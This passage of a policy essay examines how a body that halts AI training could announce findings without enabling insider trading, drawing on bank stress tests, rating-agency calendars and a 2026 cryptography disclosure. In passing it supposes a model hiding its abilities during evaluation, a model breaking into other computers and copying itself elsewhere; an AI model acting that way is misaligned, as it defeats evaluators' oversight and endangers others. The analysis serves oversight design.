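Once the information has leaked, the FCA recommends publishing it as soon as possible, even while markets are open. Otherwise people who saw the leak can trade against people who didn't. The body should use its website or a regulatory news service so that everyone gets the full text at the same time. It might also warn the exchanges, which can briefly suspend trading in D, C and P while investors read the text.

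If the body publishes something by mistake, the FCA recommends leaving it up. This recommendation is in the FCA's May 2026 update but wasn't in its 2020 advice. Britain's official budget forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, made such a mistake on 26 November 2025. Shortly before the chancellor's budget speech, it put its forecast on its website at an address that outsiders could guess. Computers at 32 internet addresses opened the file 43 times in about half an hour, and journalists reported the contents. The office then took the file down, but traders already had the main figures, so removing it only made the details harder for everyone else to check.

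A leak of D's *provisional* finding is more awkward, because publishing it could hurt D over a decision that the council might still reverse. But if the finding body said nothing, people who had seen the real document could trade against those who had only heard rumours. The body could publish the draft, clearly marked as provisional, with D's reply and the date of the vote. If that were the rule, though, a government that wanted to force the council to act could leak the draft on purpose, knowing that the body would have to publish it.

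The FCA also recommends a quick investigation by independent experts, with published conclusions where appropriate. The budget forecaster's inquiry took five days and included a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. It found that someone had also opened the previous forecast early, in March. The forecaster's chairman resigned the day the report came out. An internal inquiry might have been less willing to look for earlier failures. Investigators of a leak at a finding body shouldn't come from D's home country or from a government that voted on the halt.

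Securities regulators are responsible for finding out who traded, so the finding body would have to work through one. Most of these regulators, including those in the United States, Austria and Singapore, have signed a 2002 agreement run by the International Organization of Securities Commissions. The signatories share trading, bank and brokerage records, including the names of the people who control an account. The SEC could list unusual trades in D, C and P before the leak, ask Singapore's regulator who placed them, and compare the names with the insider list.

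This method works less well for relatives and friends, who aren't on the list, and for bets from anonymous cryptocurrency accounts, where investigators usually have to trace the money until someone exchanges it for ordinary currency. Marked copies can also help. If each government's draft has slightly different wording, a quotation in a newspaper may show which copy leaked. But marked copies can't show where a trader got the news, because a trade doesn't reveal the draft's wording.

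### Planted rumours

Someone can also profit by faking a leak when no halt is coming. Suppose a trader sells 100,000 of C's shares short at $97, then spends $8,000 on halt contracts, pushing their price to 25 cents. If investors take this for a leak, C's shares fall to $92.50 and she can buy them back for a profit of $450,000. If the contracts become worthless, she loses only the $8,000 she spent on them. Forging a draft finding might work even better than buying contracts.

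In August 2000 Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old who had lost money betting against the technology company Emulex, sent a news service a fake press release saying that Emulex's chief executive had quit and that the company would restate its earnings. The shares fell by about 60% before trading stopped, and they recovered most of the loss that day. Jakob made about $240,000 and went to prison. American and European law both forbid this kind of manipulation, even if the trader has no real secret.

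If the finding body denied false rumours, its silence would confirm the true ones, which is the same problem D faces. It could instead refuse to discuss any inquiry and comment only on documents that appear online, either calling them forgeries or publishing the genuine text. Digital signatures on real findings would let trading computers and journalists reject most forgeries in seconds.

Betting prices need a different rule, because anyone with $8,000 could make the price of a halt contract jump. If the body treated every jump as a leak, that person could force it to publish. It should first look for other evidence of a leak, such as a quotation from the draft or an unexplained copy of the file.

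### Staff who need to raise the alarm

Secrecy can hide mistakes as well as prevent insider trading. If only a dozen people may see the evidence on D's model, fewer people can spot a flawed test. Someone who does spot one may be afraid to ask a colleague for advice, because the colleague might not be on the insider list and the body monitors staff for leaks.

In the most serious case, an evaluator thinks a clearance is dangerously wrong. She believes D's model was hiding its abilities, but her manager disagrees and training continues. In Europe, telling a journalist could be an unlawful disclosure, although EU law gives whistleblowers some protection. In the United States, SEC rules prohibit stopping anyone from reporting possible securities violations to the agency. In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements broke this rule. But the evaluator's complaint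 that the model is dangerous may have nothing to do with securities law.

The treaty should therefore give staff a duty to report these concerns and should name the people who may receive them, such as an independent safety officer and a designated official in each member state. Reporting to them would be part of an evaluator's job, so it ought to be lawful under MAR. The recipients would join the insider list and couldn't trade. If the safety officer didn't answer within a week, the evaluator could go to the national officials.

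This adds perhaps a few dozen people who might leak, but the risk would be worth taking if they caught even one mistaken clearance. The body could also promise to publish staff objections alongside each finding. An evaluator who knew her objection would be published in a few weeks would have less reason to call a journalist now, unless she thought it was unsafe to let D's model train for that long.

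## What did regulators learn from releasing bank stress-test results?

Bank regulators already do much of what a finding body would have to do. They examine listed companies in private, reach conclusions that will move share prices, and publish them. Ordinary bank examinations stay confidential, but since 2009 US regulators have published the results of stress tests, which estimate how much each bank would lose in a severe recession. *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?* (Goldstein and Sapra, 2013) describes the 2013 US scenario, in which unemployment rises to 12% and share prices fall by more than half.

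The result of a stress test is mainly the ratio of a bank's capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, to its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. Suppose a bank has $10 billion of capital and $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the test's hypothetical recession costs it $6 billion. Its ratio falls from 10% to 4%. If the minimum is 5%, the bank is $1 billion short. It may have to cut its dividends and buybacks, or sell new shares, which leaves existing shareholders with a smaller part of the company. In the United States, the result normally also sets the bank's "stress capital buffer", the extra capital it must hold against losses, as Reuters explains. A stress test can therefore move a bank's share price.

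### The 2009 test

In February 2009, during the financial crisis, US regulators announced a test of the 19 largest American banks, which held about two-thirds of the banking system's assets. Some investors feared that the government would nationalise banks that did badly, and others expected the test to hide the banks' problems. Between 23 and 25 February, officials explained what would happen to a bank that was short of capital. Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke told Congress that he saw no reason to nationalise any bank. The Treasury published the terms on which it would supply capital to any bank that couldn't raise enough from private investors.

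On 24 April the regulators published their method, gave the banks their results privately and asked them to keep the results secret. Hennessey (2009), in *Should bank stress test results be public*, doubted that the secret would last the planned ten days. Publication then slipped to 7 May, which extended the wait to thirteen days. If twenty people at each bank knew, and each had the one-in-a-thousand daily chance of leaking assumed earlier for D's case, the chance of at least one leak was over 99%. Some results did leak before the release, when the press reported that Bank of America needed about $34 billion.

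The official figure, published at 5 pm on 7 May, was $33.9 billion. Ten of the 19 banks were short of capital, by $75 billion in total. Most forecasts had put the total between $100 billion and $200 billion. The banks then raised about $100 billion from investors. Only GMAC, a car lender that later became Ally Financial, had to use the Treasury's backstop.

Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, used event studies to find out how much of this investors already knew. They left out GMAC, which wasn't listed, and grouped the other 18 banks by whether they turned out to be short of capital. The table gives each group's average abnormal return over three days.

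| News in 2009 | Banks with a shortfall | Banks without one |
|---|---|---|
| Test announced (9–11 February) | −1.2% | −1.3% |
| Consequences explained (23–25 February) | +24.6% | +1.9% |
| Method published (23–27 April) | −3.9% | +3.2% |
| Results published (6–8 May) | +12.8% | +3.1% |

The weak banks' shares jumped in February, before anyone had named those banks, while other banks' shares barely moved, so investors must have had a good idea which banks would need help. The weak banks' shares rose again in May, when the Fed declared those banks short of capital, probably because the shortfalls were smaller than investors had feared.

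Investors hadn't guessed the size of each bank's shortfall. Among banks they had expected to be equally weak, an extra shortfall of 1% of assets went with a return about 1.1 percentage points lower. This finding is fragile. It comes from only 18 banks, and nobody recorded what investors expected, so the economists used each bank's February jump as a stand-in for its expected shortfall. Without that stand-in, the size of the shortfall has no detectable effect. The leak about Bank of America is less of a concern, because the results were similar when the economists measured returns over fourteen days instead of three.

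The largest movement in the table came when officials explained the consequences, more than two months before any results were published. Similarly, investors in D might have guessed that its model was close to the halt trigger without knowing how long a halt would last or who else would have to stop.

### Do investors still react?

Later tests took place in calmer years, and most banks passed. Average price changes can also hide investors' reactions. If one bank's shares rise 3% on its result and another's fall 3%, the average change is zero even though both results surprised investors. *Evaluating the Information in the Federal Reserve Stress Tests* (Flannery, Hirtle and Kovner, 2015) therefore averages the size of the moves, regardless of direction.

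A study of nine stress-test releases between 2009 and 2015 found that, over the three days around a release, tested banks' share returns differed from what market movements explained by an average of 2.75%, up or down, compared with 1.52% over three ordinary days. Much of the difference came from 2009, when the average was over 9%. Without that year, the figures are 2.04% and 1.31%, and the gap of 0.73 percentage points equals about $440 million for a bank valued at $61 billion, the sample average. Trading volume also rose around the releases.

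Share prices also moved at large banks that hadn't taken the test, by 2.38% against a usual 1.80%. The effect was greater for banks whose shares usually moved with those of the tested banks, so investors seem to have learned something about banking in general. Investors could likewise learn something about every developer with a similar model from a finding against D.

Each year from 2013 to 2015, the Fed released each bank's projected losses and capital, then about a week later announced whether it objected to the bank's plans for dividends and buybacks. In all three years the first release moved the tested banks' shares more than the second. Once investors had the numbers, they could work out much of the Fed's decision. They could likewise work out much of the council's decision from D's test score if the finding body published it before the council voted.

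Markets kept reacting to the results after the tests became routine. According to DS News, a later paper by Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Samantha Zeller still found a significant response to releases in recent years. The paper again measured how far shares moved in either direction over three days and whether trading volume was unusually high.

Stress-test failures are rare. Ahnert et al., in *Regulatory stress testing and bank performance*, count 31 failures and 361 passes in their share-price sample, and warn against drawing strong conclusions from so few failures. They add that a single failure can move a bank's shares considerably.

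### The afternoon of 13 March 2012

In 2012 the Federal Reserve lost control of the timing of its stress-test release. On Monday 12 March it announced that it would publish the results on Thursday at 4:30 pm (Federal Reserve, 2012). It published them on Tuesday instead, after the country's largest bank had already announced its own.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| Monday evening | The Fed learns that someone may have released information by accident |
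| Tuesday, around midday | The Fed tells many banks that it will publish at 4:30 pm that day and that they may speak afterwards |
| 3:04 pm | JPMorgan announces that it has passed |
| 3:58 pm | U.S. Bancorp announces that it has passed |
| 4:00 pm | The New York Stock Exchange closes |
| 4:30 pm | The Fed publishes all 19 results |

News reports disagreed about why the Fed moved the date. CNNMoney's *JPMorgan Chase raises dividend. Stock soars* (2012), published within an hour of the release, reports that the Fed published early after JPMorgan's announcement. American Banker's *JPMorgan Leads Banks Set to Raise Dividend After Stress Test* reports the Fed's explanation that some banks had already disclosed their results.

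A senior Fed official gave reporters a different account. According to Banker & Tradesman, the official said the Fed learned of the possible release of information on Monday evening. The official also said JPMorgan's announcement had nothing to do with the new date and resulted from "less-than-perfect communication", according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan dividend irks Fed, surprises investors*.

The official's account is more convincing, because JPMorgan's rivals support it. *How JP Morgan Chase Scooped The Fed* (The Wall Street Journal, 2012) reports that several of them said the Fed had told them to stay quiet until it published the results. It puts the Fed's message to the banks around midday, three hours before JPMorgan spoke. The rivals were angry with JPMorgan and had no obvious reason to protect it or the Fed. But the Fed official didn't explain what had leaked or who had received it.

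JPMorgan may not have meant to break an embargo. One person familiar with its talks with the Fed described an honest misunderstanding on both sides. Another said JPMorgan had received no specific guidance about timing and had shown the Fed a draft of its news release. The Fed was also publishing its monetary policy statement that day, so its senior officials were busy.

JPMorgan had permission to raise its quarterly dividend from 25 to 30 cents and had authorised $15 billion of buybacks. Its shares closed 7% higher at $43.39. An index of 24 American banks rose 4.6%. Bank of America gained about 6% and U.S. Bancorp almost 5%.

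Citigroup's shares also surged before the close. Half an hour after the close, investors learned that Citigroup, MetLife, SunTrust and Ally had failed the stress test. Shares of Citigroup, MetLife and SunTrust fell in after-hours trading; Ally was not listed. Anyone who had bought Citigroup after 3:04 because JPMorgan's news seemed good for all banks had paid too much.

The silent banks knew their own results and saw their shares move in response to other banks' results, but the Fed had asked them not to speak. Silence can also suggest that a bank failed. Suppose investors know that 15 of 19 banks passed but not which ones, so each bank has a 21% chance of having failed. If ten of the banks that passed announce it early, the four that failed are among the nine still silent, and each silent bank now has a 44% chance of having failed.

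D would face the same problem if the finding body examined several developers at once and a rival announced its own clearance early. The body would do better to give every developer the same written instruction, with an exact time, and get each one's agreement before sending any result, because a phone call asking everyone to wait would be a weak safeguard.

### How regulators publish results now

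The Fed now gives about two weeks' notice before it publishes stress-test results. On 13 June 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) announced that it would publish that year's results on Friday 27 June at 4:30 pm, after the stock market closed. RegReport's *Fed's 2025 stress test shows banks well positioned to withstand severe recession* (2025) reports that the Fed expected banks to wait until after 4:30 pm on Tuesday 1 July before disclosing their plans for dividends and buybacks or their preliminary capital buffers.

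This two-business-day wait gives every bank time to examine and understand its result, according to the Federal Reserve's *Dodd-Frank Act Stress Test* (2026). It also prevents a race like the one in 2012, because the Fed has already published all the banks' results and they may all start speaking at the same time. The drawback is that for two trading days each bank's managers know about payouts that investors can only estimate.

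The Federal Reserve (2026) announced on 9 June that it would publish that year's stress-test results on Wednesday 24 June at 4 pm. Because the results wouldn't change any bank's capital requirement, it no longer made banks wait to disclose their plans. They could do so at any time, subject to other laws.

The European Banking Authority (EBA) normally coordinates an EU-wide stress test every two years. It published the 2025 results for 64 banks at 6 pm Paris time on Friday 1 August, after the main European exchanges had closed. It was noon in New York, where some large European banks are also listed, and shares were still trading. Banks usually comment on their results the same evening.

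The European Banking Authority's stress test has had no pass mark since 2016. Supervisors use the results to help decide how much capital each bank should hold, so a weak bank gets a higher requirement instead of publicly failing the test. A body that issues findings on AI capability couldn't copy this, because a halt trigger is a pass mark and D's training has to either stop or continue.

### Does fear of the market soften the verdict?

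European regulators published stress-test results for 91 banks in July 2010. Only seven failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland passed. Four months later Ireland agreed to an €85 billion rescue package, largely because of its banks' losses. In July 2011 the Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the next test with a capital ratio of 10.4%, more than twice the 5% minimum. Less than three months later, governments had to rescue it and break it up.

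One reason regulators passed these banks may be that they feared how markets would react. If the test had assumed that a European government would default, investors could have concluded that officials expected a default, just as officials were trying to persuade them otherwise. The 2010 test counted losses on government bonds that banks held for trading, but not on those they planned to keep until maturity.

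A test can also miss a danger because it measures the wrong thing. Dexia relied heavily on short-term borrowing and couldn't replace it when lenders lost confidence. The test measured capital, so Dexia might have passed even a harsh version. Similarly, D's model could score below the limit on the agreed research tasks and still be dangerous in a way the tasks don't cover.

Either way, regulators lost credibility. Goldstein and Sapra note a widespread belief that the 2010 test did little for the regulators' reputation. Money and Banking's *An Open Letter to Randal K. Quarles* describes doubts, lasting until at least 2014, that European tests were severe enough. Even a correct clearance from a body with such a reputation would do little to lift D's shares.

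The American record is mixed. Soon after the 2009 test, newspapers reported that regulators had first put Citigroup's shortfall at about $35 billion, then lowered it to $5.5 billion after the bank persuaded them to count deals it hadn't yet completed. Outsiders couldn't easily tell whether this was a fair correction or a concession to a bank in trouble. They would have the same difficulty if the finding body revised its finding after reading D's reply, unless it published its reasons.

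In 2012, by contrast, the Fed failed Citigroup with a ratio of 4.9% against a minimum of 5%. Some analysts had thought Citigroup the bank most likely to beat expectations. The gap was small enough that regulators who wanted to avoid frightening investors could probably have closed it. Banker & Tradesman also reports that in several cases the Fed estimated larger losses than the banks did.

The Fed could be strict because Citigroup could stay in business after failing the test. In 2009 the Treasury had promised capital to any bank that needed it. European regulators had no comparable common rescue fund in 2010, so they had more to fear from failing a large bank. On this reasoning, a finding body would be under even more pressure to be lenient, because its verdict would stop D's most important project and could lower share prices around the world.

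It wouldn't have to falsify a score to give in. It could simply ask for stronger evidence. D's model completed 83 of 100 tasks, against a limit of 80%. If the rule is that the score must reach 80%, D has met the trigger. If the body instead requires the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above 80%, a score of 83 is too low, and the model would have to complete 87 tasks:

$$0.87 - 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.87 \times 0.13}{100}} \approx 0.804$$

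The effective limit has then risen from 80 to 87 without any change to the agreement. Demanding more certainty may be reasonable, but the body should choose its standard before it sees any scores or knows which company would suffer.

Publication can make such softening harder. Goldstein and Sapra argue that publishing results disciplines regulators as well as banks, because outsiders can check whether regulators followed their own method. They suggest that the 2009 test may have succeeded largely because regulators said in advance what passing required and what would happen to banks that failed.

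### When publication does harm

Goldstein and Sapra favour publishing stress-test results because it makes the financial system more stable, but they describe several ways it can backfire. For example, banks insure one another against bad luck by trading assets and lending to each other, which they can do only while nobody knows which of them will be unlucky. Economists call the loss of this insurance through early disclosure the Hirshleifer effect.

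Goldstein and Leitner built a model of this effect, which Goldstein and Sapra summarise. Each bank's assets have some value, and a bank suffers an extra loss if that value falls below 1. Say four banks are worth 1.3, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.8, and nobody knows which is which. They can pool their assets, and each ends up with the average:

$$\frac{1.3 + 1.2 + 0.9 + 0.8}{4} = 1.05$$

All four banks are safe. If a regulator publishes the individual values, the two strong ones have no reason to share, and the two weak ones suffer the extra loss.

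Publishing nothing works less well in a crisis. If the values are 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6, the average is 0.9, so pooling saves no banks. Publishing every value saves the two strongest. But if the regulator reveals only which bank is the weakest, the other three can pool their assets at an average of exactly 1, which saves all three. The best policy in this simple version is to publish nothing in good times and just enough to make pooling work in bad times. In the final version of the model, published in *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018), the best policy can be full disclosure, no disclosure, a single cutoff or something more complicated, depending on the conditions.

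This argument for secrecy is weak in D's case because developers don't insure one another against a halt, and D can't hide among healthier companies once it has to stop training.

Managers may also prepare for the test instead of running the bank well. They might choose loans that look good in the regulator's scenario but earn less over time, or copy the regulator's model instead of building their own. Goldstein and Sapra therefore advise regulators not to reveal the full model. Similarly, if D knew the exact research tasks, it would be tempted to train its model to do badly on them. The finding body could publish the trigger and the method but keep the tasks secret.

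Bad news can also cause a run. Depositors may withdraw their money from a sound bank because they expect others to do so, and a public announcement gives them all that reason at once. D has no depositors, but if P has borrowed heavily to build data centres, its lenders might refuse to renew their loans for fear that others will refuse first.

Finally, traders may do less of their own research if regulators publish everything, so regulators may learn less from share prices. Flannery and colleagues looked for this effect and didn't find it. Tested banks attracted more analysts after disclosure began, and the analysts' forecasts were no less accurate. Even if the effect occurred, the finding body would lose little, because D's share price is a poor guide to what its model can do.

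Goldstein and Sapra suggest limiting several of these harms by publishing totals instead of each bank's result. The Fed planned to do this with its Covid-19 analysis in June 2020. Schoenholtz and Cecchetti objected in *If the Fed Puts its Stress Test Results in the Shadows* that withholding individual results would make the tests less credible, and that disclosure was the main point of the tests.

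Totals would work badly for a halt. Suppose the finding body announces that one of six listed developers has met the trigger but doesn't name it. Each is worth 100, or 60 if it has to stop indefinitely. Investors who can't tell them apart value each at:

$$\frac{5}{6} \times 100 + \frac{1}{6} \times 60 \approx 93.3$$

Five innocent developers lose almost 7% of their value, and anyone who knows the sixth developer's name can make about 36% by shorting its shares.

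### Where the comparison breaks down

Investors know weeks ahead when regulators will publish stress-test results, and they can't infer from the date which banks have failed. If the body that issues findings on AI capability published only adverse ones, announcing a publication date would be enough to make investors sell.

The body could instead test every developer each quarter and publish all the results together. But banks' capital usually changes slowly, while a model can pass a capability limit at any point in a training run. With tests every 13 weeks, a model that passed the limit at a random moment would train for another six and a half weeks on average before anyone tested it. If passing the limit marks real danger, the body may have to act between test dates, and it would then lose the protection of a timetable.

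It would also have far fewer companies to examine. The Fed can publish results for 19 or 32 banks at once, which lets investors compare them and makes a single failure less conspicuous. Only a handful of developers train the most capable models, and an urgent finding might concern just one of them.

Stress tests provide little evidence about the conditions most relevant to a halt. Flannery and colleagues caution that most of the releases they studied came in good years for banks, when few failed. The 2009 test is a closer match because it was new, investors didn't know what would follow, and the banks' survival seemed to be at stake. But it is a single event, and its results were better than investors had feared.

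The biggest difference is that a bank can usually repair a failure. Banks that were short of capital in 2009 had until November to raise it, and they knew how much they needed to the nearest $100 million. Goldstein and Sapra advise regulators to publish bad news together with a credible remedy. D can't end a halt by raising money, and it may not know what would make its model safe enough to continue.

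The nearest substitute is a clear route back to training, such as the safety thresholds in Alaga and Schuett's scheme. In the earlier example, a six-month halt reduced D's value from 100 to about 98, and an indefinite halt reduced it to 60. If the finding doesn't say how long the halt will last and investors think the two outcomes equally likely, D is worth about 79. If the body then confirms that the halt will last six months, D's shares rise to about 98, a gain of 24%. The weak banks gained almost exactly as much in February 2009, when officials explained what failure would mean. D's figures are invented, so the match is a coincidence, but in both cases shares rise because investors no longer have to price in the worst outcome.

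## When and how should the finding be announced?

In the last example, D's shares rose 24% once investors learned how long the halt would last. Investors therefore need time to read a finding's terms before trading. The Fed gives them that time by publishing stress-test results after the New York market closes. A halt would also hurt companies listed in Amsterdam and across Asia, including TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips.

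| Market | Affected company | Main session, local time | Main session, UTC in winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Nvidia, Anthropic | 9:30–16:00 | 14:30–21:00 |
| Amsterdam | ASML | 9:00–17:30 | 08:00–16:30 |
| Tokyo | SoftBank | 9:00–11:30, 12:30–15:30 | 00:00–02:30, 03:30–06:30 |
| Seoul | SK Hynix | 9:00–15:30 | 00:00–06:30 |
| Taipei | TSMC | 9:00–13:30 | 01:00–05:30 |
| Hong Kong | Z.AI | 9:30–12:00, 13:00–16:00 | 01:30–04:00, 05:00–08:00 |

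On weekdays in winter, at least one of these markets is open at any time between midnight and 21:00 UTC, since Hong Kong closes just as Amsterdam opens. All of them are closed for three hours on a weekday evening and for 51 hours at the weekend, from New York's close on Friday until Tokyo and Seoul open on Monday. Both closures are an hour longer in summer.

Some trading continues outside these sessions. American shares trade after hours until 01:00 UTC, then overnight on private venues, and pre-market trading starts at 4 am in New York. Nextrade, a smaller Korean exchange, opens at 23:00 UTC. In December 2025 Nasdaq asked the SEC to let it trade for 23 hours each weekday. In winter its one-hour break would start at 01:00 UTC, when Tokyo and Seoul are open, so any weekday announcement would come while at least one exchange was open.

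The weekend is safer because after-hours trading in New York ends at 01:00 UTC on Saturday, and American index futures and Nextrade don't start until 23:00 UTC on Sunday, 46 hours later. But prediction markets stay open, and some cryptocurrency platforms offer weekend trading in contracts that track Nvidia's share price.

### The Friday rule for government debt

The EU already restricts when rating agencies can publish their assessments of how likely governments are to repay their debts. A downgrade can raise a country's borrowing costs within minutes. Under a 2013 law, an agency must publish a calendar each December of its rating dates for the following year. For ratings that the government didn't ask for, the dates must be Fridays, with no more than three a year for each country. The agency must publish after EU exchanges close and at least an hour before they reopen. It must also tell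 the government a full working day ahead, so that officials can point out factual errors. Until publication, the rating counts as inside information.

As with stress tests, a calendar like this would stop investors from guessing D's result from the date. The notice period would give D a last chance to correct mistakes, but D's managers would also know the final decision while New York was trading on Friday. The rule also protects only European exchanges, because an agency may publish at 17:30 in Paris, when New York has four and a half hours of trading left.

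Rating agencies can depart from the calendar if they explain why. S&P downgraded France on Friday 17 October 2025, six weeks before the scheduled date. A finding body would need a similar exception for urgent cases, and investors would quickly learn that an unscheduled announcement meant bad news.

Announcing the finding at a weekend gives people time to read it before markets open, but doesn't prevent prices from falling. S&P downgraded the United States on the evening of Friday 5 August 2011, after Treasury officials found a $2 trillion error in its draft that afternoon. The S&P 500 fell 6.7% on Monday. Worries about European debt contributed to the fall, and the prices of US government bonds rose despite the downgrade.

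### The cryptography statement of 5 December 2026

The closest real example of an official secret about AI capability became public in stages. On Saturday 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had first told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

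*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that AI companies and officials had been talking privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that they were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics that could help break encryption. The government asked the companies to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. The request came weeks before the public warnings, according to a New York Times story summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The NSA wanted any further research to be done by a small team that coordinated closely with the agency.

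The table gives New York times and follows Bitcoin, which relies on elliptic-curve cryptography to authorise payments.

| Time | Event | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 1 December | Market close | about $59,600 |
| Wednesday, by 3:19 pm | The NSA urges a faster switch to new encryption | |
| Wednesday night | Cloudflare's chief executive posts hints | about $59,300 |
| Thursday morning | Sell-off | low near $50,900 |
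| Thursday | The Financial Times traces the warning to unpublished discoveries at both companies | |
| Early Saturday | Sell-off continues | below $41,000 |
| Saturday, around midday | Joint statement | $43,300, then $44,700 within three minutes |
| Saturday, mid-afternoon | | about $43,200 |

Wednesday's official notices were only hints. The NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but didn't name any algorithm. According to Matishak and Martin's *Feds* (2026), the NSA also told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, including some that cryptocurrencies use. The NSA didn't say that anyone had broken these methods. That day it described the discoveries as a significant threat, but it and the other agencies denied any "immediate and widespread threat" in their joint statement.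 Reuters couldn't reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

Bitcoin had hardly moved by Wednesday night, hours after these notices. Then Matthew Prince, who runs the listed internet company Cloudflare, wrote on X that the company had been "briefed on something" and couldn't yet give all the details. When asked what was affected, he told followers to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography was. Bitcoin fell 14% by the next morning (Torpey, 2026, *Cloudflare CEO Sparks Massive Crypto Sell-Off With Encryption Warning*). Prince deleted one of his more alarming replies and softened his message at about 2 am.

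The timing suggests that the posts mattered more than the official notices. However, BNN Bloomberg's *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) links the fall to the agencies' warning, and investors may have needed an evening to understand it, as they needed a week to understand DeepSeek. Some old Bitcoin wallets had also started moving coins. Traders who had borrowed to buy Bitcoin then had to sell, which made the fall worse. By Saturday, forced closures of cryptocurrency bets had exceeded $4.48 billion in 24 hours, according to 凤凰网's *AI加密安全担忧冲击币圈* (2026).

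An earlier scare had been easier to calm. Over the previous weekend, rumours about forthcoming Anthropic research had helped push Bitcoin just below $58,000. *Bitcoin gets a respite, rallies past $60,000 as it dodges quantum threats* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the price climbed back to nearly $61,000 on Tuesday after Anthropic clarified the matter. Saturday's statement worked only briefly, probably because it didn't tell Bitcoin's owners whether the weakness affected them.

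Anthropic's shares couldn't trade on Nasdaq that Saturday, so stock investors had the rest of the weekend to read the statement. Bitcoin trades on weekends, and its price moved more than 3% in three minutes. The companies didn't say whether they had chosen Saturday because the stock market was closed. The government had been less careful about shares. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) covered the government's first notice 41 minutes before New York closed.

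A finding body could avoid much of this confusion by publishing one complete text. NIST, the US standards agency, posted its own statement at 5:33 pm on Thursday, according to the page's timestamp (NIST, 2026). Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that the statement named no algorithms and that NIST's home page didn't link to it. Anyone the body briefs early, including executives at P, should also agree beforehand to add nothing to the official text until it is public.

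### How long can a stop order stay private?

Waiting for Friday could be dangerous if D's model is trying to break into other computers on a Tuesday. The finding body's treaty could let the director issue a stop order, an instruction to halt training until the council votes. The director could send the order privately and publish it later, or send and publish it at the same time.

Publishing at once leaves insiders no time to trade, and outsiders can start checking whether D has obeyed. The encryption case shows the weakness of a private order, because VandeHei couldn't establish whether every company had paused. But with an immediate announcement, thieves learn that D's model is worth stealing before anyone has secured its weights. D's engineers might also learn of the order from the news while the run is still going.

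A private order gives D time to stop the run and lock the weights, but investors who buy C's shares before the announcement lose money. Suppose 50 million shares trade during a New York session at $97, when a halt would make them worth $70. The buyers overpay by $27 a share, or $1.35 billion in total, while nearly all the sellers have no inside information and gain by luck.

The delay also creates time for leaks. The NSA's request stayed private for weeks, but a pause by a few researchers is much harder to notice than 100,000 idle chips. Even there, Torpey reports, the press learned that OpenAI's Mark Chen had told researchers to stop using its AI on mathematics that could break encryption. With the one-in-a-thousand daily chance assumed earlier for each person, the risk of at least one leak is:

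| Time until publication | 50 people know | 500 people know |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 1% | 6% |
| 6 hours | 1% | 12% |
| 21 hours | 4% | 35% |
| 3.5 days | 16% | 83% |

If the body published only on Fridays, a stop order issued at a random time would go unannounced for three and a half days on average. By then hundreds of engineers at D and P would probably know, and a leak would be likely.

A better rule would be to publish as soon as D has secured the weights if the main trading sessions are closed, and otherwise at New York's next close. In winter, the longest wait would be 21 hours, if the order is sent just as Tokyo opens. The body should publish sooner if the secret leaks. A delay of a few hours is easier to reconcile with D's duty in London and Frankfurt to publish as soon as possible.

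In the most urgent cases, safety should come before orderly trading. If D refuses to stop, or its model has already copied itself elsewhere, other companies may need a warning immediately, even while the New York markets are open.

### Could trading halts or live scores work better?

Fixed reporting dates suit findings that can wait, and they give exchanges time to prepare. But a fixed date also lets anyone with inside information know exactly when a bet will pay off, which makes short-dated options more attractive.

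Releasing the finding immediately, at any hour, minimises the number of people with an advantage. It's also the simplest rule to enforce, because no one at the body can choose a time that favours one country's investors. But trading programs react in milliseconds, while a person needs perhaps an hour to work out whether a halt covers D's rivals. Programs that misread the text could move prices a long way before anyone corrected the error.

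A more radical option is to publish every test score as soon as the evaluators have it. C's price would then adjust after the first score, the repeat test and each later step, and an evaluator would have little left to sell. It wouldn't make C's shares any less volatile overall, however. At a 10% chance of a halt, C trades at 97 and will end at either 70 or 100. The average squared price change is:

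$$0.1 \times (70-97)^2 + 0.9 \times (100-97)^2 = 81$$

Now suppose the body publishes the repeat test first. In the earlier example, 22.5% of models passed it, which took C to 88. The other 77.5% failed, which would take C to about 99.6. The average squared change on the day of the test is about 23.5:

$$0.225 \times (88-97)^2 + 0.775 \times (99.6-97)^2 \approx 23.5$$

The remaining 57.5 comes when investors learn whether there is a halt. Publishing the score early brings forward about 29% of the total and makes the final shock smaller, but the total stays at 81.

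Live scores have other drawbacks. Publishing a first score that the evaluators themselves distrusted would harm D. Rivals could follow D's progress, and thieves would know when its model became worth stealing. Publishing scores only after a second team had checked them would reduce the first problem, but it would bring back a short period of secrecy.

A trading halt, in which an exchange suspends trading in a share, lets the body publish during the day without anyone trading at an outdated price. Nasdaq already does this while companies release important news, and companies listed there must normally notify it at least ten minutes before publishing such news during the day. When a share's main American exchange halts trading for news, the other American exchanges stop trading the share too.

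American exchanges also automatically pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moves more than about 5% from its recent average and stays there. That is too little time to read a redacted finding. Market-wide pauses start only when the S&P 500 falls 7%, and a halt affecting mainly AI companies might not cause a drop that large.

The body would need to arrange trading halts in several countries within minutes, covering D, C, P and D's rivals. If it missed a company, traders would sell that company's shares instead. They could also sell index funds, because Nvidia is a large part of the American market. Every exchange employee who received the request would know that something was coming.

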